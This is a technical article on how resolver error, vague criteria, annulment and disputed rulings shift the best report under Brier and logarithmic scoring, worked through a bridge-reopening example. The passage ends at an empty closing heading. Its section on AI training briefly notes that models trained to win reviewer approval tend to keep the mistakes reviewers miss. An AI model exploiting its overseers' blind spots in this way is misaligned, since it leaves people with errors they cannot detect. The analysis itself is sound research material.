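# How noisy, ambiguous or disputed resolution changes scored probability reports

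## Scored forecasts and the outcomes they are scored against

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services, forecasting tournaments and, more recently, AI developers collect these forecasts and grade them with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Someone has to record the outcome, such as an observer who reads a gauge, a website administrator who reads the news, or a committee that votes. The recorded outcome usually matches what happened, but a forecaster who suspects it may not can often expect a higher score by reporting a number other than their probability of the event. How much the two numbers differ depends on how the recorded outcome can be wrong.

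Brier, then at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the best-known scoring rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier objected that weather forecasters graded on an arbitrary scale start "playing the system" by studying what the scale rewards and neglecting the weather. Brier's rule instead penalizes forecasters by the squared distance between their stated probabilities and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. In the paper's worked example, ten forecasts of rain received an average penalty of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 0.3 every time would have received 0.42. The paper does not discuss errors in the rain record.

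### The event and the record

A forecasting website might ask in spring whether the Harbour Street bridge will reopen to traffic before 1 June. On or after that date, a resolver records the answer. The resolver may be a person, a panel, a vote among holders of a crypto token, a data source or an AI system. The website scores each forecast against the recorded answer, even if that answer is wrong.

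| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | event | 1 if the bridge reopened in time, 0 if not | |
| z | recorded outcome | what the resolver enters, 1 or 0 | |
| p | belief | the forecaster's probability that y = 1 | 0.80 |
| r | report | the probability the forecaster states | the forecaster's choice |
| q | resolution probability | the forecaster's probability that z = 1 | 0.73 |
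| e0 | false-positive rate | chance that z = 1 when y = 0 | 0.05 |
| e1 | false-negative rate | chance that z = 0 when y = 1 | 0.10 |

Only the forecaster can see p, so the scorer needs a rule that gives the forecaster an incentive to report r = p. The two error rates can differ. A resolver might mistake a ribbon-cutting for a reopening (a false positive) less often than they overlook a reopening with no press coverage (a false negative). *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) models a noisy record in the same way and shows that the record carries no information about the event exactly when e0 + e1 = 1. In that case, the resolver is as likely to enter 1 for a closed bridge as for an open one. In the bridge example, the rates sum to 0.15, so the record is noisy but still useful.

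### Why honesty pays when the record is right

Subtracting the squared distance from 1 turns Brier's penalty into a reward:

Brier score = 1 − (r − y)²

A forecaster who says 0.80 scores 0.96 if the bridge opens and 0.36 if it stays shut. Brier added up the squared distances for rain and for no rain, which doubles the penalty, so his original score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Rewards and penalties are both still used, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and most recent authors prefer penalties. The choice doesn't change the forecaster's best report, and neither does multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant to it.

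The other common rule is the logarithmic score:

Logarithmic score = ln r if y = 1, and ln(1 − r) if y = 0

The logarithmic score has a maximum of 0 and no minimum. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, uses the logarithmic score.

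Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster can maximize their expected score only by reporting their true probability of the scored outcome. A rule is merely proper if some other report can match the expected score of the true probability but none can exceed it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and find the idea in a 1952 paper by Good.

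For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Assume for now that the resolver never errs, so that z always equals y. The forecaster gives probability p to earning 1 − (1 − r)² and probability 1 − p to earning 1 − r², so the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p + 2pr − r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term. That term is zero when r = p and lowers the score for every other report, so r = p is the unique best choice. The forecaster loses the middle term, p(1 − p), to uncertainty, whatever r is.

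With p = 0.80 the numbers come out as follows.

| Report r | Brier score if y = 1 | Brier score if y = 0 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | −0.526 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | −0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 | −0.545 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −∞ |

Both expected scores peak at a report of 0.80 but fall off at different rates. Under the Brier rule, a report ten percentage points too high or too low worsens the expected score by 0.01, and a report of 1.00 worsens it by 0.04. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 1.00 has an expected score of negative infinity. Waggoner (2017), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, proves the corresponding result for the logarithmic score: the expected shortfall from reporting r when one believes p equals the relative entropy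 between the two distributions, which is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise.

Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the website scored forecasts by 1 − |r − y|, using the absolute distance between report and outcome instead of the squared distance. A forecaster who believed 0.80 would average 0.68 by reporting 0.80 and 0.80 by reporting 1. Everyone with a belief above one half would therefore report certainty, which is the kind of gaming that worried Brier.

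The argument assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. A contest that pays only the top finisher breaks that assumption, even if the resolver makes no mistakes.

### What happens when the record can be wrong

The proof used a single fact about y, namely that the forecaster gives it probability p of being 1. Now let the resolver make mistakes. The website computes the score from z, to which the forecaster gives probability q of being 1, and the same algebra yields an expected score of

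1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The best report is now r = q. This holds for any strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, because such a rule elicits the probability of whatever variable the scorer applies it to, and on any real forecasting platform that variable is z. The bridge forecaster believes the event has probability 0.80 but expects the resolver to enter a 1 with probability p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0 = 0.73, so a report of 0.73 has the best expected score.

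Weather researchers also reached this conclusion. Ferro (2017) writes in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that when observers measure the truth with error, proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. A person who reports 0.73 on many questions like the one about the bridge will, in the long run, outscore a person who reports 0.80, although 0.80 is the better forecast of the bridge. Ferro also notes that changes in the quality of the observations from year to year can hide real changes in the quality of the forecasts, so a weather service might improve its forecasts while its average score stays the same. Ferro's examples include tornadoes and aircraft icing. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, list several sources of observation error,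 including faulty instruments and the reconstruction of one quantity from another, as when a service infers rainfall from radar.

The scoring rule is still strictly proper for z, and a forecaster who reports q is being honest about z. But a reader who takes the 0.73 on the website for the probability that the bridge will open will be misled.

A question writer can remove the gap between an event and its resolution by defining the event as what a source reports. If the question is whether the city's road database will list the bridge as open on 1 June, a mistake in the database doesn't make the resolution wrong, but this doesn't help people who wanted to know about the bridge itself. Metaculus acknowledges both kinds of question in its rules. Some are about what a named source will publish, while others are about the truth and accept a source such as the US Centers for Disease Control as a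 good enough approximation. Metaculus concedes that in many cases it is unclear which kind the writer intended.

### Four ways the event and the record come apart

A resolver can simply make a mistake. Suppose the bridge reopens on 29 May, but on 1 June the administrator searches the news, finds only an old article about delays, and enters 0. Here y and z both have definite values, but they differ. This is the case that e0 and e1 describe well. If somebody notices the error in time, the platform may correct it, and Metaculus reserves the right to re-resolve questions for this reason.

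The question's wording can be at fault instead. Suppose that on 29 May the city opens the bridge to buses and bicycles but not to cars. It is then unclear whether the bridge has reopened "to traffic". The resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the resolver records a question as yes or no, allow two careful readings, with y equal to 1 under one and 0 under the other. An error rate helps little here, because until somebody picks a reading there is no agreed event for the resolver to get wrong. The forecaster needs a probability of yes under each reading and a probability that the resolver will adopt that reading. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract and warns that when two diligent forecasters read them differently and both readings are reasonable, one forecaster will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

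Annulment cancels a question, so nobody receives a score for it. Suppose it emerges in May that the Harbour Street bridge never closed and that a newspaper had confused it with its neighbour. A bridge that never closed cannot reopen, so the website withdraws the question and z has no value. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, and resolves it as "Ambiguous" when the facts themselves remain too uncertain. It scores neither kind. Cancellation is harmless to the forecaster if it is equally likely whichever way the event turns out. Otherwise, the scored questions are a skewed sample of the questions asked.

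Some rulings are disputed. Suppose the contractor's log records the first car crossing at 11.40 p.m. on 31 May, but the city's traffic camera recorded it at 12.20 a.m. on 1 June. The website enters 1, forecasters who had reported low probabilities appeal, and a panel of three reverses the entry by two votes to one. There may well be a fact about when the car crossed, but the panel's vote determined z, so predicting z means predicting how the panel will vote. The result can also depend on who decides. At Metaculus only administrators can resolve questions, though for some important ones the platform gives the decision to a named individual or group that it calls a Resolution Council. Where forecasters can lobby the people who decide, or vote themselves, they may be able to influence z, and a fixed error rate cannot account for that.

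These cases overlap. The dispute over buses and bicycles could easily end in an appeal, or in an annulment that half the forecasters consider a clear error.

### Resolved questions as labels for AI systems

Much of the recent interest in this problem comes from machine learning. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which works badly where the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples come from safety research, such as deciding how much a test of an AI system's honesty reveals about how the system behaves elsewhere. On such tasks a reviewer's approval does not prove that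 an answer is correct, and training a model to win approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues look elsewhere for remedies, but forecasting is attractive for this problem because one can wait for the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions built from news reports. They showed it only information available before a cutoff date and rewarded it with the logarithmic score once the answer was known. No human had to rate the model's reasoning, but a second language model had to read later news to determine the answers. They discarded questions that the second model could not resolve with high confidence, and acknowledged that its remaining errors add noise.

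Other groups have made similar choices. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five strictly proper rules as training rewards. It also uses a fixed external resolver and leaves out questions without an unambiguous answer. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its training questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and defines the outcome as whatever a question's resolution criterion determines. All three papers write the outcome as y or Y in the reward formula, but the value they use is the one the resolver entered, which is z.

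## How resolver error shifts the best report

The resolver can enter a 1 in two ways. The event may happen, with probability p, and the resolver may record it correctly, with probability 1 − e1. Or the event may fail to happen, with probability 1 − p, and the resolver may enter a 1 by mistake, with probability e0. Adding the two gives the resolution probability:

q = (1 − e1)p + e0(1 − p)

= e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p.

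For the Harbour Street bridge, this is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.73. Other fields use the same formula. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it for medical tests, where p is the share of people who have a disease and q is the share who test positive. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves it for mislabelled examples used to train machine-learning systems.

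The best report under the Brier score is r = q, as derived earlier. The same is true under the logarithmic score, where the forecaster's expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above q, so the maximum is at r = q.

The formula assumes that the resolver's mistakes depend only on whether the event happened. If the forecaster knows something else that makes mistakes more or less likely, such as that the administrator is on holiday in June, e0 and e1 should be the rates for that situation. A forecaster who is unsure of the rates can use their average estimate of each, because q is linear in each rate, as long as their uncertainty about the resolver is unrelated to their uncertainty about the event. A forecaster who has never thought about error rates may also get close to q by watching how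 often similar questions resolve yes.

### The belief that needs no shift

One belief stays where it is. Setting q = p in the formula and solving gives

p = e0/(e0 + e1),

which for the bridge is 0.05/0.15, or one third. At that belief the two kinds of mistake cancel: the forecaster expects a missed reopening with probability 1/3 × 0.10 and an imaginary one with probability 2/3 × 0.05, and both products are 0.033. Subtracting one third from each side of the shift formula shows what happens elsewhere:

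q − 1/3 = 0.85 × (p − 1/3).

Every other belief therefore moves 15% of the way towards one third. A belief of 0.80 falls to 0.73 and a belief of 0.10 rises to 0.135. Beliefs of 0 and 1 map to 0.05 and 0.90, so a forecaster who faces this resolver should never report anything outside that range.

When the two error rates are equal, the fixed point is one half. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) extends this to questions with any number of possible answers. If the resolver's errors are equally likely to produce any wrong answer, the noise pulls the best report towards equal probabilities for all the answers, making it less certain than the forecaster's belief.

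Unequal error rates can instead push the report away from one half, making it look more confident. With the bridge rates, a belief of 0.45 becomes a report of 0.4325. A belief of 0.52 becomes a report of 0.492, so someone who reads it as a yes-or-no prediction will think the forecaster expects the bridge to stay shut, when the forecaster thinks it slightly more likely to open.

All this assumes that e0 + e1 is below 1. If the sum were above 1, as it would be for a resolver who had read the question backwards, the best report would fall as the belief rose. Liu and Chen point out that such a source is still useful, because anyone who knows about the problem can swap its zeros and ones.

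### The cost of ignoring the noise

A forecaster who reports p instead of q loses (q − p)² in expected Brier score. For the bridge, that is 0.07² = 0.0049. The gap between q and p is (e0 + e1) times the distance from p to the fixed point, so the loss grows with the square of the total error rate. Halving both error rates would cut the loss to a quarter.

The noise itself lowers the expected score far more than reporting 0.80 instead of 0.73 does. With a perfect resolver, the bridge forecaster would expect a score of 0.84. With this one, they expect 0.8029 if they report 0.73 and 0.7980 if they report 0.80. Choosing the better report therefore avoids only 0.0049 of the drop.

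The benefit of adjusting for the resolver is also hard to see in a track record. If the resolver enters a 1, which happens 73% of the time, a report of 0.80 outscores a report of 0.73 by 0.033. If the resolver enters a 0, 0.73 outscores 0.80 by 0.107. It would take about 640 independent questions like this one for the expected advantage of 0.73 to reach twice its standard error. A forecaster who compares the two policies over one season could easily conclude that adjusting for the resolver hurts.

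Under the logarithmic score the loss is the relative entropy between q and p:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

For the bridge, the loss is 0.0142. Every strictly proper rule has a loss of this general kind. Liu and Chen describe each rule by a convex function, and the loss is the Bregman divergence of that function, which is the gap at q between the curve and its tangent at the report. The shape of the curve therefore determines which mistakes lead to the largest losses, and the two common rules differ most near 0 and 1.

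| Belief p | Best report q | Brier loss from reporting p | Logarithmic loss from reporting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.0025 | 0.151 |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.0018 | 0.015 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.0049 | 0.014 |
| 0.95 | 0.858 | 0.0086 | 0.061 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.0100 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.0100 | infinite |

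### Rare events and near-certainties

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a one in a thousand chance that a bridge will collapse before 1 June. With the same error rates, the resolution probability is 0.05085, about fifty times the belief, and nearly all of it comes from false positives. If the resolver records a collapse, the chance that one happened is 0.0009/0.05085, or less than 2%. Few resolvers would wrongly report a bridge collapse 5% of the time, but the arithmetic is similar for rare events that are harder to check. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make the resolution probability about twice a belief of one in a thousand.

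The noise also removes most of the incentive to estimate small probabilities carefully. Suppose one forecaster knows that an event has a 1% chance and another puts it at 0.1%. With a perfect resolver and the logarithmic score, the better-informed forecaster scores 0.0141 more per question on average. With the bridge resolver, their best reports are 0.0585 and 0.0509, and the advantage falls to 0.0006, about a twenty-fourth as much.

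Under the logarithmic score, resolver error can make a confident report score badly on average, even when the confidence is justified. A forecaster may correctly believe that the bridge will open with probability 0.999, while the resolver will enter a 1 with probability only 0.899 because it sometimes misses a reopening. Reporting 0.999 then gives an expected score of −0.698, slightly worse than the −0.693 from answering 0.50 to every question. A forecaster who allows for a missed reopening would report 0.899 and expect −0.327.

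The Brier score limits this damage because its penalty for a single answer has a fixed maximum. Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, prefers it partly for that reason when nobody can observe the outcome with certainty. Renooij's example is predicting the course of a disease that doctors can follow only through imperfect tests while the patient is alive. An infinite penalty for being certain and wrong makes little sense if the error may be in the test.

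### Recovering the belief from the report

A reader who knows the error rates can undo the shift:

p = (q − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1).

A report of 0.73 corresponds to a belief of (0.73 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.80. Readers can recover any forecaster's belief this way when the error rates are constant and public and every forecaster reports q.

If only some forecasters on a website adjust for the resolver's errors, a report of 0.73 may come from someone who believes 0.80 and adjusted, or from someone who believes 0.73 and didn't. Applying the inverse to an unadjusted report of 0.80 wrongly raises it to 0.88.

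The reader's knowledge of the rates matters even more. The table shows the belief a reader would infer from a report of 0.73 under different assumptions about the resolver.

| Assumed e0 | Assumed e1 | Inferred belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

The last row is impossible because a false-negative rate of 0.30 would keep the resolution probability from exceeding 0.70. A forecaster who reports 0.73 must therefore disagree with the reader about the resolver. Impossible answers reveal only the largest errors, though. The other four rows are all plausible, and the report gives no reason to prefer one over another.

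A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how fragile the correction is for rare conditions. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's false-positive rate at 3.1% and its false-negative rate at 5.9%. With those rates, the inverse formula reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate was based on 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

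The inverse also fails when error rates differ between questions and the reader knows only the average rates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance but knows that the resolver's false-positive rate on this question is 0.30, because the criteria rely on a website full of rumours. With e1 still at 0.10, the best report is 0.312. A reader who applies the usual rates of 0.05 and 0.10 will infer a belief of 0.31, about fifteen times the forecaster's actual belief.

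*From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of industrial vibration alarms used to detect machine faults, found that human reviewers raise more false alarms on hard cases than on easy ones. It therefore applies the inverse separately to each pool of cases, using a range of false-positive rates for each. The range is 0.05 to 0.10 for pools with clear signals and 0.15 to 0.30 for the hardest pool. This gives a range of possible true rates for each pool, which is less convenient than a single number but harder to misread. A forecasting platform could do the same if it knew which of its questions were hard to resolve.

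### When the order of forecasts survives

Some readers care less about the exact probability than about which of several events is likeliest. A city engineer might want to know which of ten bridges to inspect first. For them constant error rates are harmless. If p is higher on one question than on another, then q is higher too, because

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − e0 − e1)(p₁ − p₂)

and the multiplier is positive whenever the error rates sum to less than 1. The gaps between forecasts shrink by 15% in the running example, but the order stays the same, and the reader doesn't need to know the rates to rely on it.

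When error rates differ between questions, the best reports can rank two events in the opposite order from their true probabilities. Suppose the Harbour Street bridge has a 70% chance of reopening and the usual error rates, so q = 0.645. A second bridge has a 60% chance of reopening, but its resolver tends to count partial openings, so e0 = 0.30 and e1 = 0.02. Its probability of resolving yes is 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.708. Forecasters who maximize their expected scores will therefore report a higher probability for the second bridge, even though they think it is less likely to reopen.

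Menon and colleagues give conditions under which varying error still preserves the order. Roughly, both error rates must depend only on the event's probability and must fall as that probability moves away from one half. The false-negative rate must also not rise relative to the false-positive rate as the event becomes more likely. They consider this pattern reasonable for people labelling images or documents, since a picture that could be a 4 or a 9 is both uncertain and easy to mislabel.

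The assumption is less natural for forecasting questions, because how hard an event is to predict has little to do with how hard it is to check afterwards. A close election may stand at 50% the night before and have an undisputed winner a day later. Most analysts may be 95% confident about whether a government is running a secret weapons programme, and a resolver could still get it wrong years afterwards.

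Research on search engines supports a similar conclusion. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) studies how to compare two document-ranking systems when some relevance labels are wrong. For loss functions with a suitable property, moderate noise at a constant rate doesn't change which system scores better on average. If the noise can vary freely between queries, this is no longer guaranteed, because some patterns of noise make the worse system look better.

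### Comparing forecasters and comparing years

The Brier and logarithmic scores can misrank forecasters even when the error rates are constant. Ferro found that they reward good forecasts of the observations, and a forecaster can win without having considered the observations. If bridges like the one on Harbour Street reopen on time in 80% of cases, a forecaster who knows this will report 0.80, while one who is too timid might report 0.70. The first averages 0.84 against the truth and the second 0.83, but against the record the first averages 0.798 and the second 0.802. Any report between 0.66 and 0.80 would beat the correct one against the record.

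Ferro's other problem is that scores change with the quality of the observations. If the website hires a more careful administrator who halves both error rates, the resolution probability rises to 0.765. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.80 then sees their average score rise from 0.798 to 0.819 without forecasting any better. More accurate resolution can also hide a decline in skill. If that forecaster became careless in the same year and began reporting 0.62, they would average 0.799, almost the same as before. Ferro's error-corrected scores, which use the error rates as an input, remove both problems on average.

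### Forecasts of a quantity

Many forecasts of a number, such as tomorrow's wind speed, give a whole probability distribution. For these forecasts, the typical error is a measurement slightly above or below the true value. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) analyses the simplest case. The true value X follows a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the instrument adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance ω². The recorded value therefore has the same mean as X but a larger variance, σ₀² + ω².

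In their illustration, the truth has variance 2 and the record has variance 3, so a perfect forecast of the truth looks too narrow when checked against the record. Its central 90% interval should miss 10% of values, but it misses about 18% of the recorded ones. A weather service that saw this would probably conclude that its forecasters were overconfident.

The logarithmic score would reinforce the mistake. Bessac and Naveau treat the score as a penalty, so lower is better. For a normal forecast with the right mean and variance v, the expected penalty against the record is, apart from a constant,

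½ ln v + (σ₀² + ω²)/(2v).

The expected penalty is smallest when v = σ₀² + ω². In the illustration, widening the forecast from variance 2 to variance 3 reduces it by 0.047. *Properization* (2018) shows a similar result for errors of other shapes, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a full distribution by averaging over every possible threshold. If the error is independent and additive, the one best report is the forecaster's distribution for the sum of the truth and the error.

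Bessac and Naveau tested how far this could mislead someone evaluating forecasts. They simulated sets of 1,000 observations with different amounts of noise and used the average logarithmic score to test whether a forecast was perfect. The test should have rejected a perfect forecast 5% of the time, but it did so more often when the observations were noisy, and the rate rose with the noise. They also scored a numerical weather model against a month of hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin, assuming a plausible amount of measurement error. A good part of the model's apparent error came from the measurements. Its logarithmic penalty was 1.97 against the measurements, compared with an estimated 1.76 against the true wind, and its CRPS was 0.82 compared with 0.73.

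This noise also affects yes-or-no questions about a quantity. If the true value has variance 2, the recorded value has variance 3, and both have mean zero, the chance of exceeding 2 is 7.9% for the true value and 12.4% for the recorded value. For a threshold of 4, the chances are 0.23% and 1.05%. The resolver's mistakes cluster where the true value is close to the threshold, so e0 and e1 depend on the threshold the question writer chose, and a single pair of rates won't fit a series of such questions.

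### Calibration against the record and against the event

Forecasters and platforms often judge forecasts by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the answer is yes on 73% of the questions where they report 0.73, and likewise for every other probability. With a noisy resolver, a forecaster can be calibrated to the true answers or to the recorded resolutions, but not to both except at the fixed point.

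A forecaster who reports q is calibrated against z. When they say 0.73, the resolver enters a 1 on 73% of the questions, but the event happens on 80% of them. A forecaster who reports p is calibrated against y but looks overconfident against z, because the resolver enters a 1 on about 86% of the questions where they say 0.95 and about 9% of those where they say 0.05. Platforms can draw their calibration charts only from z, so the second forecaster would learn from the chart to hedge and become worse at forecasting events.

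Statistical models behave like the first forecaster. Olmin and Lindsten show that a flexible model trained with a strictly proper loss on noisy labels tends toward the probability of the noisy label, so its probabilities are not calibrated to the true label. When they flipped 20% of the training labels in a small demonstration, the model's accuracy on clean data fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but its probabilities became visibly less certain, which a check of accuracy alone would have missed.

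Label errors can lower a model's stated confidence considerably. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean labels had an average stated confidence 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy. With 10% of the labels wrong, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, with 20% it was 12.3 points below, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, ignores the direction of the error, so it was similar for the clean models (7.0%) and at 10% noise (6.4%). Each noise level had only one run, and the experimenters also used mislabelled data to adjust the final probabilities, so the figures combine the effects of noise in training and in that adjustment.

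Adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to fit a noisy record can make their calibration worse. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, trained models on four datasets with the original labels, then recalibrated them using labels that simulated annotators had partly corrupted. On a dataset of US incomes, the expected calibration error against the original labels was 6.58% before recalibration. A standard recalibration method raised it to 12.31%, while the same method adjusted for the annotators' error rates lowered it to 2.35%. Ignoring the noise worsened calibration against the original labels in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and method.

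Hanada and Futami found the same effect with real human mistakes. They took photographs that people had classified into ten categories, merged the categories into animals and vehicles, and recalibrated a model to the resulting answers. The model's calibration improved against those answers but worsened against the reference labels. Collecting more photographs would not have revealed the problem, since more data with the same error rates would only make the estimate of the wrong target more precise.

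## Vague criteria and predicting which reading will be applied

The city might open the Harbour Street bridge only to buses and bicycles. To allow for that case, a forecaster must predict which reading of "to traffic" the resolver will apply, as well as estimate error rates.

Everything that could happen by 1 June falls into one of three groups:

- **Clear yes**, with probability a: cars, buses and bicycles are all crossing.
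- **Borderline**, with probability b: only buses and bicycles are crossing.
- **Clear no**, with probability 1 − a − b: the bridge is shut to everything.

Let v be the chance that the resolver counts a borderline case as yes. The resolver enters a 1 in every clear yes and in a share v of the borderline cases, so the resolution probability is

q = a + bv.

The best report is again q. If a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and v = 0.6, then q = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. This differs from the best report under either reading alone, which would be 0.2 if the resolver were certain to insist on cars and 0.7 if the resolver were certain to accept buses.

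Forecasters lose a lot by committing to one reading. A forecaster who reports 0.2 because they think "traffic" obviously means cars loses 0.3² = 0.09 in expected Brier score, and one who reports 0.7 loses 0.04. In the earlier example, a forecaster who ignored the resolver's ordinary mistakes lost only 0.0049.

The forecaster should set v according to what the resolver would do if a borderline case arose. Suppose the city would open the bridge to buses first only if it could hold a ceremony, and the local paper would then run the headline "Bridge reopens". In that case, the resolver would be more likely to enter a 1 than their general reputation for strictness suggests. If there are several kinds of borderline case, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each by the chance that the resolver would count it, and adds the products.

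Ordinary mistakes can still happen after the resolver has chosen a reading. If they occur at the usual rates of 0.05 and 0.10 whichever reading is chosen, the shift formula applies with a + bv in place of p, and the best report becomes 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.475.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the wording

If we again ignore those mistakes, a forecaster who reports 0.5 expects a Brier score of 0.75. Suppose the resolver announced in advance which reading they would use, and the choice had nothing to do with what later happened to the bridge. The forecaster would then report 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the reading, and expect 0.81 on average. The announcement therefore raises the expected score by 0.06, which is b²v(1 − v).

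Now suppose the forecaster learns exactly what will happen to the bridge but hears nothing from the resolver. They can report 1 in a clear yes and 0 in a clear no, but in a borderline case their best report is 0.6. Their expected score is 0.88. The shortfall of 0.12 from a perfect score is bv(1 − v), and knowing more about bridges cannot reduce it.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed the clairvoyance test as a check for this problem. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* explains that a question passes if somebody who could see the future could answer it definitively. In the notation used here, a question passes if b is zero. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

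### What a report of 0.5 leaves out

Forecasters with very different beliefs could all report 0.5, but a reader who sees that number on the website will probably conclude that the forecaster has no idea whether the bridge will open.

| What the forecaster believes | a | b | v | Best report | Chance of yes, narrow reading | Chance of yes, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will open fully or not at all | 0.5 | 0 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
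| A partial opening is the likeliest result | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A partial opening is certain | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster who is certain of a partial opening is unsure only which reading the resolver will apply. Milne (2008), in *Bets and Boundaries*, distinguishes vagueness from uncertainty, because a person can be certain about an event described in vague words. If they knew this forecaster's beliefs, a driver would plan another route and a cyclist would plan to use the bridge, but the report of 0.5 helps neither.

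Since a + bv lies between a and a + b, the reader can infer only that the chance of a full opening is at most 0.5 and the chance of at least a partial one is at least 0.5.

Comparing forecasts doesn't help either. Two forecasters may agree that a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, but one expects a strict resolver (v = 0.2) and the other a lenient one (v = 0.9). Their best reports are 0.30 and 0.65, and a reader will assume they disagree about the construction work. If the website then announces that buses don't count, both reports will fall to 0.2 although nothing has changed at the bridge.

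Market prices have the same defect. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses markets in which holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. Prices in these markets reflect both what traders expect to happen and how they expect the vote to go. Casual observers who read the price as the probability of the event cannot separate the two.

### Asking for the parts separately

The website could ask for a, b and v instead of a single number. It would score the forecaster's probabilities for the three groups with a three-outcome Brier score. It would score v only if a borderline case arose, and v describes only those cases, so forecasters would have no reason to distort it.

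Somebody would still have to decide which cases were borderline, and people could argue about that too. A simpler method is to ask two precise questions alongside the vague one: whether private cars will be able to cross, and whether any vehicles or bicycles will. In the example the answers are 0.2 and 0.7, and the report on the original question is 0.5. The reader can then work out that

v = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6.

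This calculation is unreliable when the two precise answers are close together. With answers of 0.48 and 0.52, changing the middle report from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the inferred v from 0.50 to 0.75. The error does little harm, though, because the choice of reading then hardly affects the forecast.

The reader could also skip v and use the range from 0.2 to 0.7. Philosophers have a similar notation for people whose beliefs don't fix a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* represents such beliefs by a set of probability functions and defines the lower and upper envelopes as the lowest and highest values in the set. The bridge forecaster's case differs slightly because they have an exact probability for each reading, and the range comes entirely from the question's ambiguity.

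Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, recommends asking about several well-defined proxies for what the asker wants to know, but warns that this leaves forecasters less attention for each question and that they may not care much about the proxies.

### When forecasters have to predict the resolver

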